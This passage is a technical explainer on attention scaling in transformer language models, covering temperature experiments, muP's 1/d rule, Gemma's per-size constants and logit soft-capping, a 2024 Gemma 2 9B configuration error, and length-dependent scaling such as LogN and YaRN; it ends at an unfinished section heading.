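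Gao and colleagues lowered the attention temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.9, which multiplies the logits by 1.11. They asked it questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with the relevant passage hidden among filler and misleading passages. They hoped sharper attention would favour the relevant passage, but accuracy fell at every proportion of misleading passages they tested. They attribute the drop to the model having learned to work at a temperature of 1. They did not report the change in entropy, but in the 4,096-key example a multiplier of 1.11 would lower it from 6.32 to 5.85 nats.

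Zare Zade and colleagues instead raised the temperature, in every head of every layer, to make a model forget particular facts. They then measured how well it predicted answers it had memorised about fictitious authors. The entropy of its next-token predictions rose with the attention temperature, though the entropy inside its heads need not have changed by the same amount. Its predictions worsened much faster for words that carried facts than for grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Recalling a fact thus seems to depend more on precise attention than producing a grammatical sentence does.

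Changing the temperature sometimes helps. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) varied it in Llama2-7B while the model answered questions using examples in its prompt, some of which had wrong labels. Tuning the temperature improved the answers, and the best temperature was higher when more labels were wrong. A higher temperature flattens attention, so the model averages over more examples and a single wrong label has less influence. The paper presents its rule for choosing the temperature as preliminary.

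### Training a model at another scale

Because the query weights can adjust to offset the constant, a model trained with a constant eight times as large may still have an entropy of 6.32 nats in the example head. It may also learn sharper or flatter attention, so the constant alone does not predict the entropy.

Changes in the weights during ordinary training can sharpen attention even when the scaling factor is fixed. Liu and colleagues tracked checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models, which use a constant factor of 1/sqrt(d), from early training to the end. In some heads, the standard deviation of the logits kept rising, roughly in proportion to the cube root of the summed learning rate, and attention became sharper.

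Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) ran the most direct experiment with different constants in *Learning to Focus*. They trained language models with 2.7 billion parameters and QK-norm on 26 billion tokens each, using attention temperatures of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and the usual 1. Every lower temperature gave a better average score on language benchmarks than 1, and 0.4 was best. They then trained models at 0.4 and 1 on 315 billion tokens. The average over seven benchmarks was 58.02% at 0.4 and 55.83% at 1.

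A temperature of 0.4 multiplies the logits by 2.5. Without retraining, this would raise beta · s from 2 to 5 in the 4,096-key head, past the freezing point. The models trained at 0.4 worked well, which may be because they learned smaller logits that offset part of the multiplier or because sharper attention helped them. Ram and colleagues reported losses and scores but not entropy, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The multiplier also changes how fast attention learns, which could account for some of the gain.

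They also changed the finished baseline model's scale from 1 to 0.4 and trained it on another 1.3 billion tokens. It scored 55.90%, slightly above the 55.42% of a copy given the same extra training at 1. Both scores were well below that of the model trained at 0.4 from the start. A short period of training was therefore enough for the model to work at the new scale, but not to gain the full benefit.

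Giorlandino and Goldt tracked attention entropy during training, although they varied the size of the initial query and key weights rather than the scaling constant. They trained one-layer transformers to fill in missing words in short children's stories. When the initial weights were small, attention became more varied over time and the model learned. When they were large enough to put the logits past the freezing point, entropy quickly fell close to zero and the model learned poorly. Models with 60 layers also failed to train from a frozen start. A model that starts frozen may therefore not learn to compensate in any practical amount of training.

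## Why do some models divide by the head dimension instead of its square root?

Some developers divide attention scores by the head dimension d because they follow muP, which assumes that training makes queries and keys align. The dot product of two aligned vectors grows in proportion to d, so dividing by sqrt(d) would leave larger logits in models with larger heads. The rule describes how the constant should change with d, so within a single model, or a family of models with the same d, 1/d is just a smaller constant than 1/sqrt(d).

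### What muP is for

Developers cannot afford to try many learning rates on a very large model, so they tune a small one and copy its settings to the large one. This often fails under standard practice because the best learning rate changes with the model's width, the number of components in each token's vector. muP adjusts the initial weights, learning rates and multipliers so that a training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

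In 2022, *Tensor Programs V* reported tuning a 40-million-parameter model this way and copying its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run, and the resulting model performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The paper defines a parametrization as a rule for changing settings as width changes. The rule does not have to set their values at any particular width. With the right multipliers, a standard network and a muP network of the same width can train identically. Determining whether a constant follows muP therefore requires comparing at least two models of different widths.

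### Why the dot product grows as d

If a model would predict better when one token attends more to another, training raises the raw score between the first token's query and the second token's key.

1. At initialisation, the query and key are independent, so the raw score is only about sqrt(d) in size.
2. The gradient of the raw score with respect to the query is the key. A step that raises the score therefore moves each query component up where the key's component is positive and down where it is negative.
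3. The change in the score is a sum of d products that are all positive. None of them cancel, so the change grows in proportion to d.

With Adam and muP's learning rates, which shrink as width grows, each query component moves by about the same amount in small and large models. If that amount is 0.1 and the key's components are Gaussian with variance 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so the raw score rises by about 0.08d.

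| Head dimension | Typical raw score at initialisation | Rise in raw score after the step | Rise in logit with 1/sqrt(d) | Rise in logit with 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 16 | 20.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 81.7 | 2.55 | 0.08 |

With 1/sqrt(d), the same step moves the logit four times as far at d = 1,024 as at d = 64, so a learning rate that suits the small model may be too high for the large one. Dividing by d instead gives the step the same effect at every size.

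Real training steps combine updates from many tokens, and these partly conflict, so queries and keys align less neatly than this. The raw score still grows in proportion to d as long as the average product of matching components does not shrink as heads get larger. muP applies the same reasoning to the model's output layer, where each output is also a sum over a growing number of components.

When logits are divided by d, their standard deviation at the start of training is 1/sqrt(d), which is 0.125 at d = 64 and 0.031 at d = 1,024, so attention starts out nearly uniform and is flatter in models with larger heads. *Tensor Programs V* warns that this difference can make a small model a poor guide to a large one, and suggests initializing the query weights to zero so that every logit starts at zero regardless of model size. The keys are not zero, so the query weights still receive a gradient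 and change at the first step. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, tried this at three widths and found that it lowered the loss by 0.001 to 0.004.

### The multiplier that goes with the rule

*Tensor Programs V* gives the scaling factor as

c = α · sqrt(d₀) / d,

where d₀ is the head dimension of a chosen base model and α is a multiplier that developers tune on the small model and keep fixed as they scale up. At d = d₀ and α = 1, the formula gives the usual 1/sqrt(d). Setting d₀ to 1 gives plain 1/d.

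| Rule, with α = 1 | d = 64 | d = 128 | d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/sqrt(d) | 0.1250 | 0.0884 | 0.0625 |
| muP with a base of 64 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 |
| muP with a base of 1 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

In both muP rows, the constant halves each time d doubles, but the rows differ by a factor of eight at every d. Knowing that a model uses muP is therefore not enough to work out its scaling factor.

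The best α depends on the other settings. For example, a larger α can offset smaller initial query weights, since α can be folded into those weights. When researchers tuned the GPT-3 model's settings, they varied the attention temperature between 1/4 and 4. The temperature had little effect compared with the learning rate and the size of the initial weights, and they left it at 1.

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2025) designed *u-μP*, a version of muP, to reduce such interactions between settings. Because separate multipliers on the query and key weights affect the size of the logits only through their product, they replaced the two with a single multiplier on the attention scores. They also dropped the base model and started all weights with variance 1. This lets developers tune the learning rate first and each multiplier separately, whereas the usual random search over all settings takes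 a hundred or more training runs.

### When the head dimension changes

A model's width is usually the number of heads times d, so developers can widen a model by adding heads, enlarging the heads, or both. Suppose they start with eight heads of dimension 128, for a width of 1,024, and want to increase the width to 8,192.

If the large model keeps the head dimension d at 128 and uses 64 heads, neither 1/d nor 1/sqrt(d) changes. The two constants differ by a factor of 11.3 in both the small and large models. As Lingle notes, any nonzero constant complies with muP when d is fixed.

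If the number of heads instead stays at eight, d rises from 128 to 1,024. The factor 1/d falls to an eighth of its previous value and 1/sqrt(d) to about a third, so the ratio of 1/sqrt(d) to 1/d rises from 11.3 to 32.

The second case is less common in large language models than the theory might suggest. A guide to muP by EleutherAI and the chip company Cerebras gives typical head dimensions as 64 and 128. Going from 64 to 128 divides 1/d by 2 and 1/sqrt(d) by 1.41, so the changes under the two rules differ by a factor of only 1.41. Any larger difference comes from the constant α.

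IBM's Granite 3.1 models illustrate this. Their configuration files set the constant directly, under the name "attention_multiplier".

| Model | Head dimension | Granite's factor | Usual factor | Usual factor divided by Granite's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 64 | 0.015625 (1/64) | 0.1250 | 8 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 128 | 0.0078125 (1/128) | 0.0884 | 11.3 |

Granite's scaling factor halves as the head dimension doubles, as muP prescribes. IBM could have followed muP equally well with 1/8 and 1/16, and the smaller model would then have matched the usual 1/sqrt(d) rule exactly. Most of the gap between Granite and other families therefore comes from the choice of overall constant, which muP leaves open. Code that ignored the setting and applied 1/sqrt(d) would make Granite's logits 8 or 11.3 times too large, depending on the head dimension.

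Lingle lists Cerebras-GPT, BTLM-3B-8K, LLM360's models, MiniCPM and xAI's Grok-1 as other models that may have used muP. Cerebras used it only for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters in a family that went up to 13 billion, so models in one family can follow different rules. Blake and colleagues cite multipliers in Grok's published code as evidence that it used muP. They also note that the GPT-4 report includes *Tensor Programs V* in its references without citing it in the text. None of this establishes that these models divide by d, because muP allows any constant when d is fixed. Confirming it requires checking each model's configuration or attention code.

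### Early measurements of the logits

*Tensor Programs V* measured how far attention logits moved from their initial values during the first four Adam steps, in transformers of different widths. Under standard settings, the movement grew with width after a single step, but it stayed bounded under muP.

This supports muP as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rule. The standard models also kept the same learning rate at every width, so the queries and keys changed more in the wider models. Dividing by sqrt(d) may have caused only part of the growth.

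EleutherAI's guide adds muP's rules one at a time to a two-layer GPT-2 model and records the size of its activations over ten training steps. Scaling the initial weights, the learning rates and the output layer stopped the activations from growing with width. Changing the attention scale to 1/d came last and had minimal effect. The guide attributes this to queries and keys lining up later in training, after the ten steps measured. Together, the two tests suggest that muP's learning rates account for much of the early stability.

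*Tensor Programs V* reports longer runs on two-layer transformers with the number of heads fixed at four, so the head dimension d grew with width. The best learning rate stayed roughly constant under muP. The paper also reports that settings carried over when the number of heads grew at a fixed d, or when both changed together.

Very small heads were an exception. In a translation model with four heads, the researchers looked for the best attention multiplier at full width, where d was 128, and at a sixteenth of that width, where d was 8. The results at d = 8 were noisy, and the best multiplier did not carry over. When they kept d at 128 in the narrow model, the best multipliers matched, but because d was then the same in both models, this does not test whether 1/d is the right rule. The researchers recommend keeping d at around 32 or more in the small model.

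### Keeping 1/sqrt(d) inside muP

Lingle compared the two constants in 2024, leaving muP's other rules in place. He trained 24-layer language models at three widths on about 33 billion tokens each, trying five learning rates for every model. All heads had d = 128, so wider models had more heads.

| Width | Heads | Best loss with 1/d | Best learning rate with 1/d | Best loss with 1/sqrt(d) | Best learning rate with 1/sqrt(d) |
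|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 3.695 | 2⁻⁶ | 3.758 | 2⁻⁸ |
| 512 | 4 | 2.953 | 2⁻⁶ | 2.962 | 2⁻⁶ |
| 2,048 | 16 | 2.511 | 2⁻⁶ | 2.525 | 2⁻⁶ |

Scaling by 1/d gave a lower loss than 1/sqrt(d) at every width, although the difference was only 0.014 in the largest model. With 1/d, tuning the smallest model also reliably identified the best learning rate for the larger ones. With 1/sqrt(d), it would have given a learning rate four times too low for the larger models, raising the loss by 0.03 at the largest size. High learning rates also worked less well with 1/sqrt(d). At a learning rate of 2⁻⁴, the widest model reached a loss of 3.306 with 1/sqrt(d) and 2.563 with 1/d.

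This is puzzling if muP's theory is the whole explanation. Because d never changed, both constants complied with muP, so the best learning rate should have carried over with either.

Numerical precision explained the failure. Lingle had used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, for activations and gradients. Repeating the smallest model's runs with three random seeds did not change the result. When he also switched to 32-bit numbers, the best learning rate with 1/sqrt(d) moved to 2⁻⁶, the same as in the larger models. The loss fell to 3.719, which closed more than half the gap to 1/d. He found the same pattern with heads of dimension 32.

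A plausible reason is that bfloat16 rounds large logits more coarsely. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, and an error of that size noticeably changes an attention weight. With the same initial weights and learning rates, a scaling constant 11.3 times as large makes the logits larger and makes them change faster. Lingle did not test this mechanism.

His experiment is therefore evidence about the size of the constant, not about how it should change with d. The same is true of his largest test, in which the best of three learning rates carried over from a 2-million-parameter model to one with 10 billion. Those models all used 1/d, but if they kept his default d of 128, the constant was the same in every model.

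### Is the alignment assumption right?

The argument for 1/d assumes that queries and keys are aligned enough that their dot product grows in proportion to d. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) questioned the corresponding assumption for the rest of the network. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using three optimisers and four parametrizations.

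The researchers measured alignment by how much larger a layer's output is than the sizes of its weights and inputs alone would imply. An output that sums n terms grows as sqrt(n) without alignment and as n with full alignment. muP's derivation assumes full alignment between the weight updates and the inputs. The measured alignment varied over training and between layers, and the researchers concluded that the existing theory may be too conservative. The best learning-rate scaling was often one that muP's assumptions rule out.

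Settings carried over from small models to large ones under all four parametrizations. Standard parametrization outperformed muP when each type of layer had its own rule for scaling the learning rate. muP is therefore one workable way to scale up a model, but developers can reuse a small model's settings without it.

The alignment measurements cover layers that multiply inputs by weights, whereas an attention score multiplies two activations, so they apply to 1/d scaling only by analogy. If query-key alignment were also partial, the raw score would grow faster than sqrt(d) but slower than d. For example, growth as d to the power 0.75 would require dividing the scaling constant by 1.68 when d doubles, compared with 1.41 under the usual rule and 2 under muP. In a family with head dimensions of 64 and 128, a modest change in α could compensate for the differences between these rules.

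### Grouped-query attention

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which complicates muP in another way. *GQA-μP* (2026) found that under the original muP rules, the best learning rate shifted when the number of key heads changed. The models still passed the usual check that activations stay the same size as the model grows. The problem appeared only in the size of the weight updates. EleutherAI's ten-step test also checks activation size, so passing it does not guarantee that settings will carry over.

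The paper's correction raises the learning rate of the key and value weights and leaves the attention constant unchanged. If r query heads share each key head, the multiplier is (1 + sqrt(r))/2, or 1.5 for the four-to-one sharing in Llama 3 8B. The correction brought the best learning rates much closer together, but results became noisier as the number of key heads fell. The researchers suggest avoiding grouped-query attention when it is critical that settings carry over. The size of the logits therefore depends on the learning rate of the key weights as well as on the constant.

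### What 1/d means for a trained model

Given the same initial weights, a model that divides by d starts training with flatter attention than one that divides by sqrt(d), but larger queries and keys can offset this.

Suppose a head with d = 128 has to give one key a logit of 10 while the other keys' logits stay near zero. The raw score for that key must be about 113 with a scaling factor of 1/sqrt(d), but 1,280 with 1/d. To reach 1,280, the components of the query and key would have to grow from a typical size of 1 to at least 3.2, even if the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

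Without QK-norm, nothing in the architecture prevents this growth, so a trained 1/d model doesn't necessarily have flatter attention than a conventional one. For Granite 3.1 8B to have the same attention weights as a conventional model with the same head dimension, the differences between its raw scores would have to be 11.3 times as large.

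## How has Gemma's scaling constant changed between sizes and generations?

Gemma, Google's family of open language models, has used three rules for its scaling factor since 2024. Most Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use the standard 1/sqrt(d). The 27-billion-parameter model in both generations uses a slightly smaller factor, which depends on the model's width. Gemma 4 uses a factor of 1, and the learned gains of QK-norm determine the size of its logits.

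### The setting and its values

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 multiply their attention scores by the inverse square root of query_pre_attn_scalar, a number in their configuration files. A setting of 256 gives a factor of 1/16, and a larger setting gives a smaller factor. The code in vLLM, a program for serving language models, computes the factor by raising the setting to the power −0.5. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gemma2* describes the setting itself as a scaling factor for the attention scores, which is slightly misleading.

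In MaxText, Google's own training library, query_pre_attn_scalar is the multiplier itself, while in Hugging Face the multiplier is one over the square root of that value. A model with 168 in its Hugging Face file therefore has about 0.077 in MaxText. For Gemma 4 the value is 1, which gives the same factor under both definitions.

| Model | Head dimension d | Constant | Factor | Ratio to 1/sqrt(d) | QK-norm | Soft-capping of attention logits |
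|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 256 | 256 | 0.0625 | 1 | No | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256 | 256 | 0.0625 | 1 | No | 50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 128 | 144 | 0.0833 | 0.943 | No | 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 256 | 0.0625 | 1 | Yes | None |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128 | 168 | 0.0772 | 0.873 | Yes | None |
| Gemma 4 31B, local layers | 256 | 1 | 1 | 16 | Yes | None |
| Gemma 4 31B, global layers | 512 | 1 | 1 | 22.6 | Yes | None |

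### Why the 27B models differ

In most transformers, dividing the width by the number of heads gives the head dimension. Gemma's designers chose the two separately, so they differ.

| Model | Width | Query heads | Width divided by heads | Head dimension | Constant used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 288 | 256 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16 | 224 | 256 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 32 | 144 | 128 | 144 |
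| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 8 | 320 | 256 | 256 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 32 | 168 | 128 | 168 |

The two 27B models scale attention using the width divided by the number of heads, and the others use the head dimension. The width divided by the number of heads is 144 in a Hugging Face configuration file derived from Google's Gemma 2 27B, and 168 in a Gemma 3 27B configuration that a user posted in a Hugging Face discussion of a loading error. llama.cpp also applies the width rule to both 27B models, and uses 1/sqrt(head dimension) for every other size of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The documentation of Google DeepMind's Gemma library gives the scale for the 4B model as one over the square root of the head dimension, without a numerical value.

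Under the width rule, the ratio of the scaling factor to the usual one is sqrt(h · d / width), where h is the number of query heads and d is the dimension of each head. Both 27B models have 32 query heads of dimension 128, so h · d is 4,096. Google widened the model from 4,608 to 5,376 between the two generations, which alone lowered the ratio from 0.943 to 0.873.

*Gemma 2* lists the widths, head counts and head sizes in its architecture section but gives neither the scaling constant nor a reason for it. A user asked about the mismatch between the 9B and 27B models in Google's PyTorch repository for Gemma. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists the question as open and awaiting a response.

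muP does not explain the choice. Halving the head dimension from 256 to 128 would double the factor under muP and multiply it by 1.41 under the usual rule. In Gemma 2 the factor rises by only 1.33, so the 27B departs from the usual rule in the opposite direction from muP. A simpler explanation is that someone wrote the formula for ordinary transformers, where the width rule and the head-dimension rule agree, and kept it for the 27B. That is a guess.

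The difference is small, and the models can easily offset it in training. In Gemma 2 27B, query weights 6% larger make up for the smaller factor. In Gemma 3 27B, QK-norm prevents larger query weights from having this effect, but larger gains can do the same. Software that runs the published weights still has to use the constant from training. With the usual 1/sqrt(128), the logits would be 6.1% too large before the cap in Gemma 2 27B and 14.6% too large in Gemma 3 27B.

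### What a cap of 50 does to large logits

Gemma 2 multiplies the attention logits by the scaling factor, then applies its soft-cap, 50 · tanh(z/50). The cap shrinks the differences between large logits, and the attention weights depend on those differences.

The next table shows two keys whose logits differ by 5 before the cap. Without a cap, the key with the higher logit would get 99.3% of the weight in every row.

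| Logits before the cap | Logits after the cap | Remaining difference | Weight on the higher key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 9.87 and 4.98 | 4.89 | 99.3% |
| 60 and 55 | 41.68 and 40.02 | 1.66 | 84.0% |
| 100 and 95 | 48.20 and 47.81 | 0.39 | 59.6% |

For two keys with logits near z, the cap multiplies the difference between the logits by 1 − tanh²(z/50), the slope of the capping curve at z. The slope is 0.96 at a logit of 10, 0.31 at 60 and 0.07 at 100. In effect, the softmax has a much higher temperature among keys with very large logits than among keys with small ones.

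Gemma 2's cap makes the attention weights depend on the absolute size of the logits as well as on their differences, so adding the same number to every logit changes the weights. In the earlier example, without a cap, logits of 760, 752 and 750 gave the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. With the cap, 760, 752 and 750 all become almost exactly 50 and share the weight equally, while 12, 4 and 2 barely change.

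How often the cap matters depends on the trained model's logits. If they mostly stay below about 10, the cap has almost no effect, and Gemma 2 behaves like a model without one. Heads with an attention sink are an obvious place to look for larger logits.

### From soft-capping to QK-norm

Google replaced the attention cap with QK-norm in Gemma 3. Both methods limit the logits, but QK-norm does so without compressing the differences between large ones. If all the learned gains were 1, the logits of Gemma 3 4B could range from −16 to 16. For Gemma 3 27B, the limits would be ±9.9, compared with ±11.3 under the usual scaling factor. Larger gains raise these limits.

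The cap also complicated the use of fast attention programs such as FlashAttention. These programs compute scores in small blocks and never write the full table of scores to memory, so the cap has to run inside the program, on every score. For a text of 8,192 tokens, Gemma 2's maximum, a global attention head computes about 34 million scores, whereas QK-norm rescales only 8,192 queries and 8,192 keys, before the program starts.

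Existing software could not always handle the cap when Gemma 2 came out. *llama* (Andrei and slaren, 2024) added soft-capping to llama.cpp two days after the date on Google's report, and disabled flash attention for Gemma 2 in the same change. On Hugging Face, *Default attention to eager implementation*, by the staff member lysandre, switched the 27B to the slower, plain implementation. He attributed most of the problems with Gemma 2 to having the faster implementations on by default, though he did not single out the cap. QK-norm avoids this difficulty, so speed and compatibility are a plausible motive for the change to it.

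### A factor of 1 in Gemma 4

Gemma 4 sets its attention scaling factor to 1, so it applies no fixed reduction to its scores. The llama.cpp code sets this factor before checking the model's size, so it is the same for every size, and a comment in the code reads "no pre-attn scaling". The only soft-cap in that code acts on the final predictions over the vocabulary. MaxText also sets the factor to 1 for both of the model's layer types.

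Gemma 3n, a version of Gemma 3 for phones and other small devices, may have been the first to work this way. The evidence is weak: pccx's *Gemma 3N*, a set of third-party notes on running the model on custom hardware, counts one fewer scaling instruction and one fewer tanh instruction in each attention block, which would fit a factor of 1 and no cap.

Gemma 4's local and global layers have heads of different sizes. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) gives the dimensions for the 31B model. Its 50 local layers have heads of dimension 256 and attend to the latest 1,024 tokens, while its 10 global layers have heads of dimension 512 and attend to the whole context. The usual rule, 1/√(head dimension), would give 1/16 in the local layers and about 1/22.6 in the global ones.

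With a factor of 1, the learned gains have to do this work. Let q̂ and k̂ be a query and key after normalisation but before the gains, so that their components have a root mean square of 1, and let g and w be the gains of the query and key. Leaving out the rotation for position, the logit is

z = g₁w₁q̂₁k̂₁ + g₂w₂q̂₂k̂₂ + ... + g_d w_d q̂_d k̂_d.

If the product g·w were the same for every component, it would act as the scaling factor. A product of 1/16 in the local layers or 1/22.6 in the global layers would reproduce 1/sqrt(d). The model can also learn a different product for each component, which is not equivalent to any single scaling factor.

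With gains of 1, unrelated queries and keys would produce logits with a standard deviation of about 16 in the local layers and 22.6 in the global ones. This would make attention extremely sharp, because with 4,096 keys, attention already concentrates on a few of them at a standard deviation of about 4. Gemma 4 can spread its attention more widely only if its gains are well below 1 or its queries and keys are far from random.

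One measurement suggests that Gemma 4's key gains are small. While testing a method for saving memory, Bainsla found a global layer in which 384 of the 512 key gains were exactly 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. These gains apply to the components that the model does not rotate for position. He noticed them because a numerical check failed in that layer. Multiplying by a power of two causes no rounding, so the reference error was too close to zero for the check to work.

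If the other 128 key gains in that layer were also 1/16 and its query gains were all 1, unrelated vectors would give logits with a standard deviation of 22.6/16, or about 1.4, which is close to what the usual rule would produce. The actual standard deviation depends on the query gains, which he does not report, and on those 128 key gains. The 384 identical gains also suggest that training hardly moved them from a shared starting value. If so, most of the scale in that layer comes from the designers' choice rather than from training.

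The global layers of the 31B model have no separate value weights. The value is the normalised key vector without the key gain, and the key is the same vector with the gain and rotation applied. A smaller key gain therefore flattens attention without shrinking the values that the head averages.

The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google, 2026) names QK-norm and describes the local and global layers but does not mention the factor of 1. The published weights contain the gains, so anyone can measure them. Software that ignored the setting and divided by sqrt(d) would make the logits 16 times too small in the local layers and 22.6 times too small in the global ones, leaving attention close to uniform.

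### The 2024 error in Gemma 2 9B

Google first published Gemma 2 9B with a constant of 224 instead of the correct 256. The 27B's rule, which divides the model's width by its number of heads, gives 224 for the 9B (3,584/16). The error made the attention scores 6.9% too large, since sqrt(256/224) = 1.069.

The developer Daniel Han proposed the correction in Google's model repository on Hugging Face, under the title *9B - query_pre_attn_scalar = 256 not 224*. He cited a change in Google's own PyTorch code for Gemma, and a maintainer merged the correction. Gerganov and Han (2024) made the same correction to llama.cpp in *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors* on 14 July 2024, 17 days after the date on the Gemma 2 report.

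Copies of the 9B did not automatically receive the change from 224 to 256. In *query_pre_attn_scalar = 224?*, AlexHung29629 asked why a converted copy still had 224 when Google's file had 256. In *Fix query_pre_attn_scalar value*, Dampfinchen proposed the change to 256 for a fine-tuned version. The documentation of EasyDeL, a third-party training library, gives 224 as the default for Gemma 2. A derived copy of the 9B may still have the old value, so its configuration file is worth checking.

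llama.cpp at first applied 1/sqrt(d) to all three sizes of Gemma 2, which is right for the 2B and the 9B but made the 27B's scores 6.1% too large. The developers corrected this in *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3*, after adding support for Gemma 3. The code for Gemma 3 27B already had the right constant. For that model, the change only moved the multiplication from the scores to the query, which gives the same result apart from rounding.

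Neither the 9B corrections nor the later llama.cpp fix came with a published measurement of how the model's outputs changed, so it is unknown how much harm the error did. Judging by the arithmetic, the effect on any single head is probably modest. If one key leads another by 3 logits, a 6.9% increase in the logits raises its share of the weight from 95.3% to 96.1%. In the earlier 4,096-key example, entropy falls from 6.32 to 6.03 nats. Gemma 2's cap reduces the error for large logits. After the cap, a logit of 10 is 6.7% too large, but a logit of 60 is only 2.8% too large.

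However, the error applied to every head in all 42 layers, and small changes could accumulate. The closest experimental evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that multiplying Llama's logits by 1.11 lowered accuracy. That multiplier is larger than Gemma's error, and Llama has no logit cap, so the result does not measure the effect on Gemma.

Measuring the effect directly would require running the 9B with both constants on many questions, because some answers change for trivial reasons. In Bainsla's tests of Gemma 4 31B, rounding the query to 16 bits one extra time changed 3 of 432 final answers. A difference of that size between 224 and 256 would not show that the constant was responsible.

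## Which models change the scale with context length, and by how much?

Llama 4, Reflection's Beam and the first Qwen models multiply their attention logits by a factor that grows with a token's position in the text. From about position 4,000 to about position 130,000, the factor rises by 28% in Llama 4, 31% in Qwen and 36% in Beam. Other long-context models use YaRN, whose factor depends on how far developers have extended the context window. That factor is usually the same at every text length, so switching YaRN on also changes attention in short prompts.

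In this section, 4K means 4,096 tokens, 32K means 32,768, 128K means 131,072 and 1M means 1,048,576.

### Why the length of the text matters

A query late in a long text attends to more keys, and each extra key adds to the softmax's denominator. If one key's logit is 10 higher than the others, which are all equal, that key gets 84% of the weight among 4K keys, 14% among 128K and 2% among 1M. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this attention fading.

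A length factor widens the gaps between logits so that a key's attention weight fades less as the context grows. At 128K tokens, Llama 4's factor is 1.28, which raises a key's lead over the other logits from 10 to 12.8 and its weight from 14% to 74%. At 1M tokens, the factor is 1.49 and the key's weight is 73%.

### Qwen's LogN scaling

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed multiplying the logits by ln n, where n is the number of tokens. Alibaba's first Qwen models used a version of this that begins only where the training length ends. According to Hayase and Karakida, the multiplier on a token's logits is

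max(1, ln n / ln n_train),

where n is the length of the text up to that token and n_train is the training length, which is 8,192 for Qwen-7B-Chat.

Because 8,192 is 2^13 and 32K is 2^15, the last token of a 32K prompt has a multiplier of 15/13, or about 1.15. The first 8,192 tokens keep a multiplier of 1, and the tokens in between have intermediate values. The formula has no learned parameters and is the same for every layer and head.

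The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) lists LogN scaling among the techniques that the developers applied only at inference. It describes the factor as depending on the ratio of the context length to the training length, but the formula divides the logarithm of one by the logarithm of the other, so the factor also depends on the training length itself. A context twice the training length gets a multiplier of 1.077 if the training length is 8,192 and 1.1 if it is 1,024.

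Later Qwen models use different methods. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists YaRN for Qwen 2.5, Qwen2.5-1M and Qwen 3, together with two other techniques for handling distant positions. It lists MiniCPM-128K (128K window) and Hunyuan-A13B (256K window) under methods that change only RoPE's rotation angles and so add no length-dependent scaling factor.

### YaRN applies its factor twice

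*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) extends the context window of a model already trained with RoPE. It combines two separate changes, and its strength depends on the extension ratio s, the new window divided by the original one.

YaRN's first change is to the rotation angles. RoPE rotates each pair of components at its own speed, and beyond the original window the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN divides the speed of the slowest pairs by s, leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, and blends the two treatments for the pairs in between. For the Llama models, the slowest pairs are those that make less than one full turn within the original window, and the fastest are those that make more than 32.

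The second change is to the temperature. YaRN divides the logits by a number t, which Peng and colleagues set by the rule

sqrt(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1.

The square root is there because the software applies the factor to the precomputed tables of cosines and sines used to rotate the queries and keys, which leaves the attention code unchanged. This multiplies the length of every query and every key by 0.1 ln s + 1, so their dot product grows by the square of that factor.

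| Extension ratio s | Factor on each query and key | Multiplier on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.139 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 1.277 | 1.63 |
| 32 | 1.347 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.369 | 1.87 |

The multiplier for s = 4 is the length factor of 1.296 from the earlier table of entropies.

YaRN multiplies the logits by the square of 0.1 ln s + 1, which is easy to miss. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) lists YaRN's "t" as 0.1 ln s + 1 in its table of methods, but Peng and colleagues use t for the divisor of the logits. At s = 4 the expression equals 1.139. Using that as the multiplier would increase the logits by less than half as much as YaRN does, and using it as the divisor would flatten attention instead of sharpening it.

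To find the rule, Peng and colleagues ran LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, at various extension ratios without fine-tuning. They looked for the temperature that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and fitted a curve to the results. The same values worked fairly well for Llama 2, so they suggested that the rule might carry over to other models and data.

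YaRN can be used during fine-tuning or switched on for a model that was not trained with it. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models for 400 steps at s = 16, then for another 200 steps at s = 32, with the scaling factor in place throughout. With or without fine-tuning, the factor is one constant for all tokens, heads and layers that use the rotary tables.

Two details of architecture change what the factor does:

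- Some models rotate only part of each query and key. If a model rotates a quarter of the components, tables with s = 4 multiply that quarter's contribution to the logit by 1.30 and leave the rest unchanged, which no single inverse temperature can reproduce.
- The order of rotation and normalisation matters. QK-norm before the rotation has no effect on YaRN's factor, but normalisation after the rotation removes it, because it resets the length of each vector.

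### Switching YaRN on changes short prompts too

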